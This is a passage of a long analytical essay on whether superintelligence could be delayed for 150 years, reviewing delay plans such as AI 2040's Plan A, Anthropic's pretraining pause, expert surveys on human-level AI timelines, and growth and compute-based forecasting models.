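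Both precedents also make enhancing humans first look awkward, because governments would have to be extremely strict about AI but relaxed about human enhancement, which many people find just as disturbing. Parents in the United States can already choose embryos by predicted intelligence, but many rounds of selection in a laboratory would be a much bigger step.

### Plans for a shorter delay

The best-known current plan aims for a much shorter wait. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

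The plan has four parts. Governments would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, so that progress stayed closer to its historical pace. The data centers that train leading models would publish their activities and methods. Companies in several countries would reach similar abilities, so that no project had an overwhelming lead. Progress would also be reversible if the deal broke down. For example, the United States might build its new data centers in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war.

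That last part is meant to supply the deterrent missing from the nuclear comparison. Plan A also relies on open research continuing. A secret project with smuggled chips would fall behind the legal ones, so a country would gain little by cheating. Under a complete ban, there would be no legal projects ahead of it, and the same 300,000 hidden chips might give a country the most advanced AI in the world. Such a project would become more valuable the longer the ban lasted.

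*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists seven ways the plan might fail, including the collapse of the initial treaty and slow progress on verification. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan assumed the treaty would eventually collapse. Another thought the plan required politicians to adopt the worldview of AI safety researchers by 2028, and wondered why it left out the possibility that the American government would take over the AI companies.

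Chan and colleagues propose milder tools. Governments could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, require companies to take certain safety measures before continuing, or prepare to pause particular research workloads in data centers. They warn that a badly designed rule might let a government slow down every company except its favourite. Governments would need these powers before an explosion starts, because normal lawmaking would be too slow to respond once it was under way.

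Ten years is a long delay by the standards of AI policy, but it is only a fifteenth of the delay that the anonymous author expected. Supporters of Plan A want time to make superintelligence safe, so their reason for delay disappears if they succeed. A ban would last 150 years only if safety research kept failing or people stopped wanting superintelligence on any terms.

### Whether people are refusing

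The idea of an intelligence explosion is now fairly mainstream, as the anonymous author expected. Presidents and chief executives discuss it, and the scientists who wrote about it with Chan include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Much of the public is also pessimistic. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, the Future of Life Institute found that 64% wanted no superhuman AI ever, or none until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. However, the institute campaigns for a ban, and people often give pollsters firm answers about subjects that don't affect how they vote.

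Votes on data centers are a better test of how much people will do. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centers in November 2026, and voters sided against the centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). But Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reported that opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. These are the author's people with pitchforks, but they want data centers built somewhere else or without raising their bills. A company that paid for its own power and moved to a friendlier town would meet many of their objections.

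AI companies have themselves begun to call for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably, but argues that society shouldn't trust the industry to police itself, least of all the company that is winning the race. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI wants to slow the pace.

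At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects including alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage in which Amodei called the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

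Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the new model can start from better methods when training begins.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on capabilities. Amodei suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives the median delays that such rules would cause if they applied throughout the period of rapid progress:

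| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for the longer period rest on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the 50 to 85. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous abilities, as Häggström supposes, 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks.

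Few of the people with power over AI want to stop it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though he would accept one under some circumstances. Lifland would stop research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, but if the talks failed he would resume research as slowly as America could without losing the race. Both positions depend heavily on China.

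The American and Chinese governments have taken first steps on AI safety, but none of these steps limits how fast anyone may develop AI. In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that President Trump, after meeting President Xi in November, said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In the United States, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six large technology companies have promised the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

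Governments may go further. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. In June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order shows how quickly a government can act, but it applied to models that were already public, and Americans could still use them. Restrictions on release also wouldn't stop a company from automating its research with a model it never releases.

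A serious accident might change more minds than any argument. The same experts gave a median 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Such an accident could lead to the severe restrictions that the anonymous author predicted. For them to last 150 years, people born long after the accident would have to keep enforcing them, even though breaking them would by then be much cheaper.

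## What surveyed experts expect

Researchers can ask AI experts when they expect machines to match people, and let the experts weigh the obstacles, instead of adding up the stages themselves. The main surveys ask when AI will reach human level, not when an intelligence explosion would start. Human-level AI is a reasonable substitute because AI that could do every job could also do AI research. But an explosion might start earlier, if AI could do AI research before it could do most other jobs.

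In a 2022 survey, AI researchers collectively gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2164, 142 years later and close to the 150-year claim. Other researchers in the same survey answered a slightly different question, and the date they gave even odds for was 2060.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It offered them $50 to complete a survey that took about 16 minutes, and 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those it reached.

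Two of the questions concerned human-level performance, and each went to a different group of respondents:

- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI).** Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labor (FAOL).** For any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

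Each respondent gave three dates, each with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The even-odds year is when the averaged curve reaches 50%.

| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Years away | Even odds of FAOL | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

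The 2164 forecast comes from just 202 people. The 2023 dates have more behind them, with 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL.

For several years, researchers' forecasts for human-level AI showed little sign of moving earlier. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reported a separate survey from 2019 in which 296 researchers collectively gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. The team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. The 49 whose answers could be matched had moved their collective date from 2062 to 2076, though a group that small could have shifted that much by chance.

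Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the HLMI date moved 13 years closer and the FAOL date moved 48 years closer. AI progress in those 14 months can hardly have completed 48 years of expected work, so most of the change must have come from experts reconsidering how hard the remaining work was, and they could revise their estimates again in either direction.

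### Two questions, 69 years apart

In all three surveys, the FAOL date was more than 60 years later than the HLMI date. If respondents had taken the definitions literally, it would have been no later, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was being inconsistent, but they were assigned at random, so the two groups probably held similar views.

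Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but the order of the questions may have contributed. People who got the FAOL question had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They had also named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated when that would happen. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question, unlike people who got the HLMI question.

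The instructions also differed, in that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". FAOL respondents could therefore allow for wars, bans and economic collapse. This probably explains only part of the gap. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that respondents on average gave FAOL a 20% chance by 2051 and HLMI a little over 50%. Disruption alone could account for that difference only if respondents put the chance of something derailing AI by 2051 above 60%.

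In a 2024 preprint of the same study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggested two other explanations. Respondents may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but overlooked it when thinking about tasks. They may also have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

Each question was also asked in two ways, which produced a second framing effect. Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The other half gave the chance of success within a fixed number of years. For HLMI, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2019.

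For FAOL the difference was even larger. People who named years gave a median of 70 years for a 50% chance of FAOL, while people who gave probabilities gave a median chance of only 10% within 50 years. The wording of a question can therefore add decades to a forecast. This effect can't explain why forecasts for FAOL were later than those for HLMI, because both questions used both formats equally.

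Citing 2116 or 2164 as the experts' forecast without the earlier date from the same survey would therefore be misleading. In practice, people more often leave out the later (FAOL) date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of the dates, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. When he combined the answers to both questions with equal weight, using medians instead of averages, the even-odds year was 2073.

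The earlier date may deserve more weight. Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level ability since they started working in it. At a constant pace, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This is only a rough check, because AI could reach human level in most areas of research and still fail at some tasks.

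### The job of AI researcher

FAOL requires AI to take over every occupation, while an intelligence explosion might require it to take over only one, AI research. In the 2023 survey, the even-odds date for automating AI researchers was after 2050, later than for surgeons but before the 2116 date for all occupations. Among people who named years, the average date, excluding the most extreme answers, was about 22 years earlier than in 2022.

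This forecast conflicts with the HLMI one, since machines that could do every task by 2047 could do AI research by then. Respondents also seem to have thought work like their own would be unusually hard to automate. When they named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they chose computer and mathematical jobs most often (91 answers, compared with 56 for doctors and other healthcare practitioners).

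The surveyed experts may have been right that the hardest parts of research will take a long time to automate. But programming is one of the areas where AI has taken over the most work, and it already writes most of Anthropic's code. People know the difficulties of their own jobs best, which can make those jobs look harder than others.

The survey also covered smaller pieces of AI research. Respondents put even odds on AI being able to replicate a machine-learning paper by about 2035. They expected that by about 2042 AI would be able to carry out a study from a one-sentence question and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. These dates are much earlier than the date for the last occupation and more useful for predicting an intelligence explosion.

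### Whether an explosion would follow

The surveys also asked about an intelligence explosion directly. One version gave people an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the 299 answers:

| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | Share of respondents |
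|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

The median answer was an even chance, but 47% of respondents thought the argument was probably wrong and 29% thought it was probably right.

Other respondents were asked to assume that HLMI exists and estimate what would follow. Their median estimate of the chance that technology would then improve dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within 30 years. For machines vastly better than people at every profession, the median estimate was 10% within two years and 60% within 30. These answers have hardly changed since 2016.

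Most respondents therefore expected a large acceleration eventually, but not a sudden one. This forecast covers the period after HLMI arrives, and it gives little support to a late onset. Even if HLMI did not arrive until 2116, another 30 years would end in 2146, only 120 years from now. The questions also set a higher threshold than an intelligence explosion requires, since AI research could become ten times as fast while factories and clinical trials still delayed other technologies.

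*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly, but disagreed about when. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

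### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The most recent detailed forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

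The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Its definition had two parts:

1. A commercially available AI system can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

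A footnote words the definition differently, as beating the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Some forecasters may therefore have been predicting a harder milestone than others.

The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

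The 2050 date assumes that the panel agrees before 2100, and there is a 20% chance that it doesn't. Multiplying the medians to include that chance gives a probability of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Even odds would come in about 2057. This is ten years later than the HLMI date from the 2023 survey, even though the panel's definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people. The panel also had no instruction to ignore disruption, and had to consider whether its members would agree.

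This definition is more useful than HLMI or FAOL for predicting an intelligence explosion. AI research is almost entirely non-physical, so AI that met the definition could do at least most of it.

### The scenario question

An earlier result from the same panel caused a dispute. In 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, similar to those Karger and colleagues later gave to economists. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it had actually asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened.

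The probability an expert gives a scenario is different from the share of panelists the expert expects to choose it. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win the election. Similarly, a panelist might be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report. According to the new wording, quoted in the updated post *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

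Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, and that respondents had no option for less. A co-author of the report, not speaking officially for the institute, replied that people who expected even slower progress could choose the slow scenario as the best match. That is a fair reply about how to answer, but the descriptions may still have influenced what respondents considered normal.

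The AGI question avoids the first problem, because respondents give the probability of a definite event. But that event is a panel's vote, so if AI met the definition and half of the panel still refused to call it AGI, the answer would be no.

### Who answers

The results also depend on who responds. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond. If company researchers expect faster progress than academics, as the 2025 interviews suggest, the survey's forecast dates may be somewhat too late.

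There could also be a bias in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about what the field can achieve. Surveying more of them would not remove this bias.

Only 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive, so committed believers are unlikely to have dominated the results, but many of the forecasts were quick guesses. Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

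### Accuracy so far

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not happened yet. We can check shorter-term forecasts, and recent ones have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out, however, that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had already solved three between them.

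The panel's next near-term forecast also soon looked too low. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon (the length of task that AI completes four times out of five) was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Longer-range forecasts about mathematics have missed by a wider margin. In 2023, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of proving publishable theorems by about 2045 and of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, arrived in November 2026. The survey required AI to work without further human input, so an assisted proof may not strictly count, but the forecast still looks decades too late. Respondents also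 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could do this kind of mathematics.

The institute's experts disagreed less, but their forecasts still varied widely. In 2025, a quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, though not by much. Advances they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

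Experts have also predicted progress too early. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers gave later dates in 2023 than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that can be compared, and for automating truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople. They have most clearly underestimated progress in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and benchmark scores can greatly overstate performance at work. The recent errors are therefore a good reason to move forecasts for AI research earlier, but a weaker one for occupations that involve physical work.

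Between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters raised their average estimates of how much AI would affect society by 2040. The superforecasters, who had started lower, raised theirs about twice as much.

### The chance of more than 150 years

None of these surveys asked for the probability that human-level AI is more than 150 years away, but we can estimate it. Adamczewski gives the years in which the 2023 forecasts reach 50% and 80%. A simple curve through those two points is

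$$\frac{P(t)}{1-P(t)} = \left(\frac{t}{m}\right)^k$$

where P(t) is the chance that AI has reached the milestone t years after the survey, m is the number of years to even odds, and k sets how quickly the odds rise. The table uses this curve for 2176, which is 150 years from now.

| Forecast from 2023 | 50% year | 80% year | Chance left after 2176 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of respondents | 2047 | 2110 | About 12% |
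| FAOL, average of respondents | 2110 | 2843 | About 41% |
| Both questions, median of respondents | 2073 | 2103 | About 4% |

Adamczewski's version of the FAOL date is 2110, while the published date is 2116. The figures in the last column are rough, especially for HLMI and the combined forecast, because 2176 is later than their 80% years and the results depend on the shape of the curve.

Of all these survey results, the FAOL row best supports a 150-year delay, but it mostly reflects disagreement among respondents rather than doubt they all share. Adamczewski found that one large group of respondents thought FAOL was almost certain by 2100, while another thought it had almost no chance. The average of two such groups can stay near 50% across a long range of dates even if hardly anyone's own estimate is close to 50%.

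People who named years were split in the same way. The median respondent gave FAOL a 90% chance within 100 years, but at least 15% expected it to take 200 or more years to reach a 50% chance. Some thought it would never happen, which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years, so part of the 41% is doubt that full automation is possible at all. The combined forecast in the last row has the opposite weakness, because a median gives little weight to a minority with very late dates.

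Late dates were much rarer for HLMI. At least 85% of the respondents who named years gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving within 100 years. So in 2023, only a minority expected even the automation of every occupation to take 150 years, and only a small minority expected HLMI to take that long.

These forecasts provide little evidence about the anonymous author's reason for expecting a delay, because they concern what machines could do. A successful ban would not change the answer if AI companies could have built the machines without the ban. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic about the future, 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. Opinion may since have shifted towards restraint. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of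 the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

The institute's AGI question accounts for a possible ban, because it requires a commercially available system. The median expert gives a 20% chance that the question's criteria won't be met by 2100. That 20% includes a lasting prohibition, a technical dead end, a global catastrophe and a panel that can't agree on what AGI is. It also includes AGI that arrives between 2100 and 2176, so the chance of a wait longer than 150 years must be below 20%.

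## What growth data and forecasting models predict

Forecasters can also calculate a date for human-level AI from records of economic growth, research progress or computing power. The results range from next year to centuries away, mostly because the calculations assume different rates of future progress.

### Economic growth

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, modelled economic growth since 10,000 BC and found that historical trends suggested a switch from a slow mode of growth to a fast one in about 150 years, around 2150. In the slow mode, people's impatience limits investment, because they would rather spend money now than wait for a modest return. In the fast mode, returns are so high that only the world's total wealth limits investment.

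In 2020, David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a different model to a similarly long record, and its median date for explosive growth was 2047. Two models of much the same history gave dates a century apart, so we can't infer much about the date from the growth record alone.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, revised for a journal in 2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity, which he defined as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. If information capital can easily replace labour, it makes up a growing share of the economy, and growth speeds up even though technology improves at a constant rate. In one simulation, information capital improved by 10% a year and growth exploded after about 70 years.

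Nordhaus checked American data for six signs that this was happening:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result | Time until 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Too close to the dividing line to tell | Ambiguous | None given |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | None given |
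| Capital's share of income rises | Up by about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive | Until about 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative | None given |
| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Rising, though the share of computer equipment had recently fallen | Positive | More than 100 years |
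| Hidden productivity gains from computing show up in other industries | No sign of them | Negative | None given |

The date of 2100 comes from the simulation, in which growth passes 20% a year once capital receives about 80% of all income. Capital's share was about 40% in 2015, and if it rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in 85 years. But the date depends heavily on which trend is used. The share had risen by only about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and at that rate reaching 80% would take 200 years.

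Readers in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, disagreed about how much weight the tests deserve. One thought Nordhaus would probably put the chance of a singularity before 2100 below 10%. Another asked whether his paper refuted Roodman's projection or was just one more piece of evidence.

The tests are reasonable evidence about when AI will transform the whole economy, but much weaker evidence about when an intelligence explosion will start, because AI could take over research at a few companies without noticeably changing capital's share of national income. The model also leaves out the feedback that defines an explosion, since it assumes information capital improves by 10% a year regardless of how much there is. Most of the tests would probably still fail today, when AI's effect on productivity is small and hard to measure, and they could keep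 failing until an explosion was well under way.

### Progress over twenty years

Hanson's best-known long forecast uses a much simpler method. In *AI Progress Estimate*, written after a 2012 conference on probability in AI, he guessed that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous 20 years, without noticeably speeding up. Other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. At 5% every 20 years, the whole distance would take 400 years.

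Hanson kept asking experts in other areas until 2017. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping, and Claire Cardie 20% for language. Boi Faltings thought his own field, constraint satisfaction, had passed human level 20 years earlier.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* turned the answers into dates. An answer of 5% in 2012, for example, implies this wait from 2020:

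$$\frac{20}{0.05} - 20 - 8 = 372 \text{ years}$$

The 20 is for the years of progress already made, and the 8 is for the years between 2012 and 2020. The median for Hanson's whole group was also 372 years. AI Impacts then applied the method to its own 2016 survey, which asked researchers how far their area had come since they started working in it:

| Who answered | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|
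| Hanson's experts (about 15) | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the area (8 people) | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the area (38 people) | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the area (69 people) | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 years |

The 142-year wait would end in 2162, just after the anonymous author's 150 years run out, but it comes from only eight people.

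Researchers with longer careers may give later dates because their averages include slow early decades. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents thought progress in their area was speeding up. Newcomers could also overrate recent advances, so their shorter estimates aren't necessarily right. But when respondents were asked directly how long they expected human-level AI to take, their median answer also came to 36 years from 2020.

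A constant pace is a poor assumption when something grows exponentially. One dollar earning 10% a year takes 241 years to become $10 billion. After 217 years it has reached $1 billion, a tenth of the way. Someone who assumed a constant pace would then expect to wait almost 2,000 more years, but the rest takes only 24.

Computing power for AI research grew about 1,000-fold in the two decades before Hanson's survey. If progress depends on that growth, 372 more years at the same pace would multiply computing power by about 10^56. Evolution produced human intelligence with vastly less computation than that, so the method almost certainly overstates how much progress is still needed.

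Some of the individual answers also look wrong now. Cardie's 20% implied that language would take 80 more years. Three years later, Henry Kautz's estimate of 10% implied 180 more years, though Kautz also saw a noticeable acceleration. The answer on robotic grasping looks more accurate, since robots still can't match human hands at many jobs.

### Years of trying

People have been trying to build AGI since at least 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson considered what someone should conclude if that record of failure were almost all they knew about AI. The simplest version of his method treats each year as one attempt:

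$$P(\text{success next year}) = \frac{1}{N+n}$$

Here n is the number of years of failure so far, and 1/N is the chance that seemed reasonable in the first year. Each year of failure lowers the chance a little. Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious research goals, transformative technologies and famous mathematical conjectures, and settled on an N of about 300, with 100 to 1,000 as a plausible range.

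By the end of 2026, researchers had tried and failed for 70 years to build AGI, so the formula gives a 1 in 370 chance that they succeed in 2027. The chance that they succeed within the next 150 years is 29%, which leaves a 71% chance that AGI takes longer. This method supports a very long delay more directly than any other method here.

But it treats 1960, when a few dozen people worked on AI, as an attempt equal to 2026. Davidson also tried counting increases in research effort or computing power as attempts, which puts many more of them in recent years. Overall, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100.

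Davidson meant these numbers as a starting point, to be adjusted for everything else people know about AI. By 2023 he had modeled the computing power AI would need, and the model placed full automation of cognitive work in the early 2040s. The 80% is his estimate from the record of failure alone, so it is a mistake to cite it as his forecast.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, also for Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The calculation had four inputs:

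1. How much computation training would take with the methods of 2020.
2. How fast better algorithms would reduce that amount.
3. How fast computation would get cheaper.
4. How much somebody would spend on one training run.

The first input was by far the most uncertain, so Cotra based it on comparisons with biology. An AI might need anywhere from about 10^24 operations, as many as a human brain performs while growing up, to about 10^41, as many as all the nervous systems in the history of evolution performed. Cotra gave most of the weight to cases in between, in which developers train a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a human brain.

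Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050, with roughly a fifth of the probability after 2100. Two years later Cotra moved the median to about 2040, partly because AI that only sped up AI research might have transformative effects. The forecast Cotra made in early 2026 for AI progress that year was again too slow.

Cotra's assumption about hardware has held up well. The report expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and improvements in chips have since halved it about every three. The assumption about software was much too cautious. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, but recent improvements have halved it about every four and a half months.

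Even the evolution estimate does not easily lead to a 150-year wait. A tenth of the chips that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform about 10^27 operations in three months. Reaching 10^41 would require hardware, spending and algorithms to improve by a combined factor of 10^14. That would take 150 years at an average of 24% a year, but the combined improvement has recently been more than tenfold a year. Physical limits could stop the improvement early, though. Davidson and colleagues' estimates of how much chips and chip production can improve give a combined factor of about 10^11, so better software would have to supply at least another factor of 1,000.

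### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project became widely known for "AI 2027", an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, though he still thought 2027 was the most likely year. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

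The project's current model tracks "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the software that uses it. The model estimates when AI will pass three milestones:

- **Automated Coder.** A leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** A company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.
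- **Top-expert-dominating AI.** AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

As AI gets better at coding, researchers can run more experiments. AI also gets better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the project calls research taste. Both improvements speed up the growth of effective compute, which makes the AI better still.

The model originally used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. In early 2026 Kokotajlo assumed the 80% horizon would have to reach one year. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for the best model in May. If a year of work is 2,000 hours, the horizon would have to double a little over nine times. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that would take until mid-2029. He expected the horizon to reach one year sooner because he thought the doubling time would shorten.

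In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two methods, one based on revenue and the other on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They extrapolated uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means no help.

Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one had therefore risen from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lengthened this doubling time to about three and a half months, because Anthropic's newest model was unusually far above the trend, and used five months in its forecasting model. The adjustment is sensible, but it shows how much of the forecast depends on judgment.

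The project's forecasts have moved in both directions:

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in 2028 | Not given separately |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher around the end of 2028 | Slightly earlier than in April |
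| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

The dates moved later at the start of 2026, mainly because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved them earlier again because time horizons were doubling faster and Claude Opus 4.6 was better than Kokotajlo had expected.

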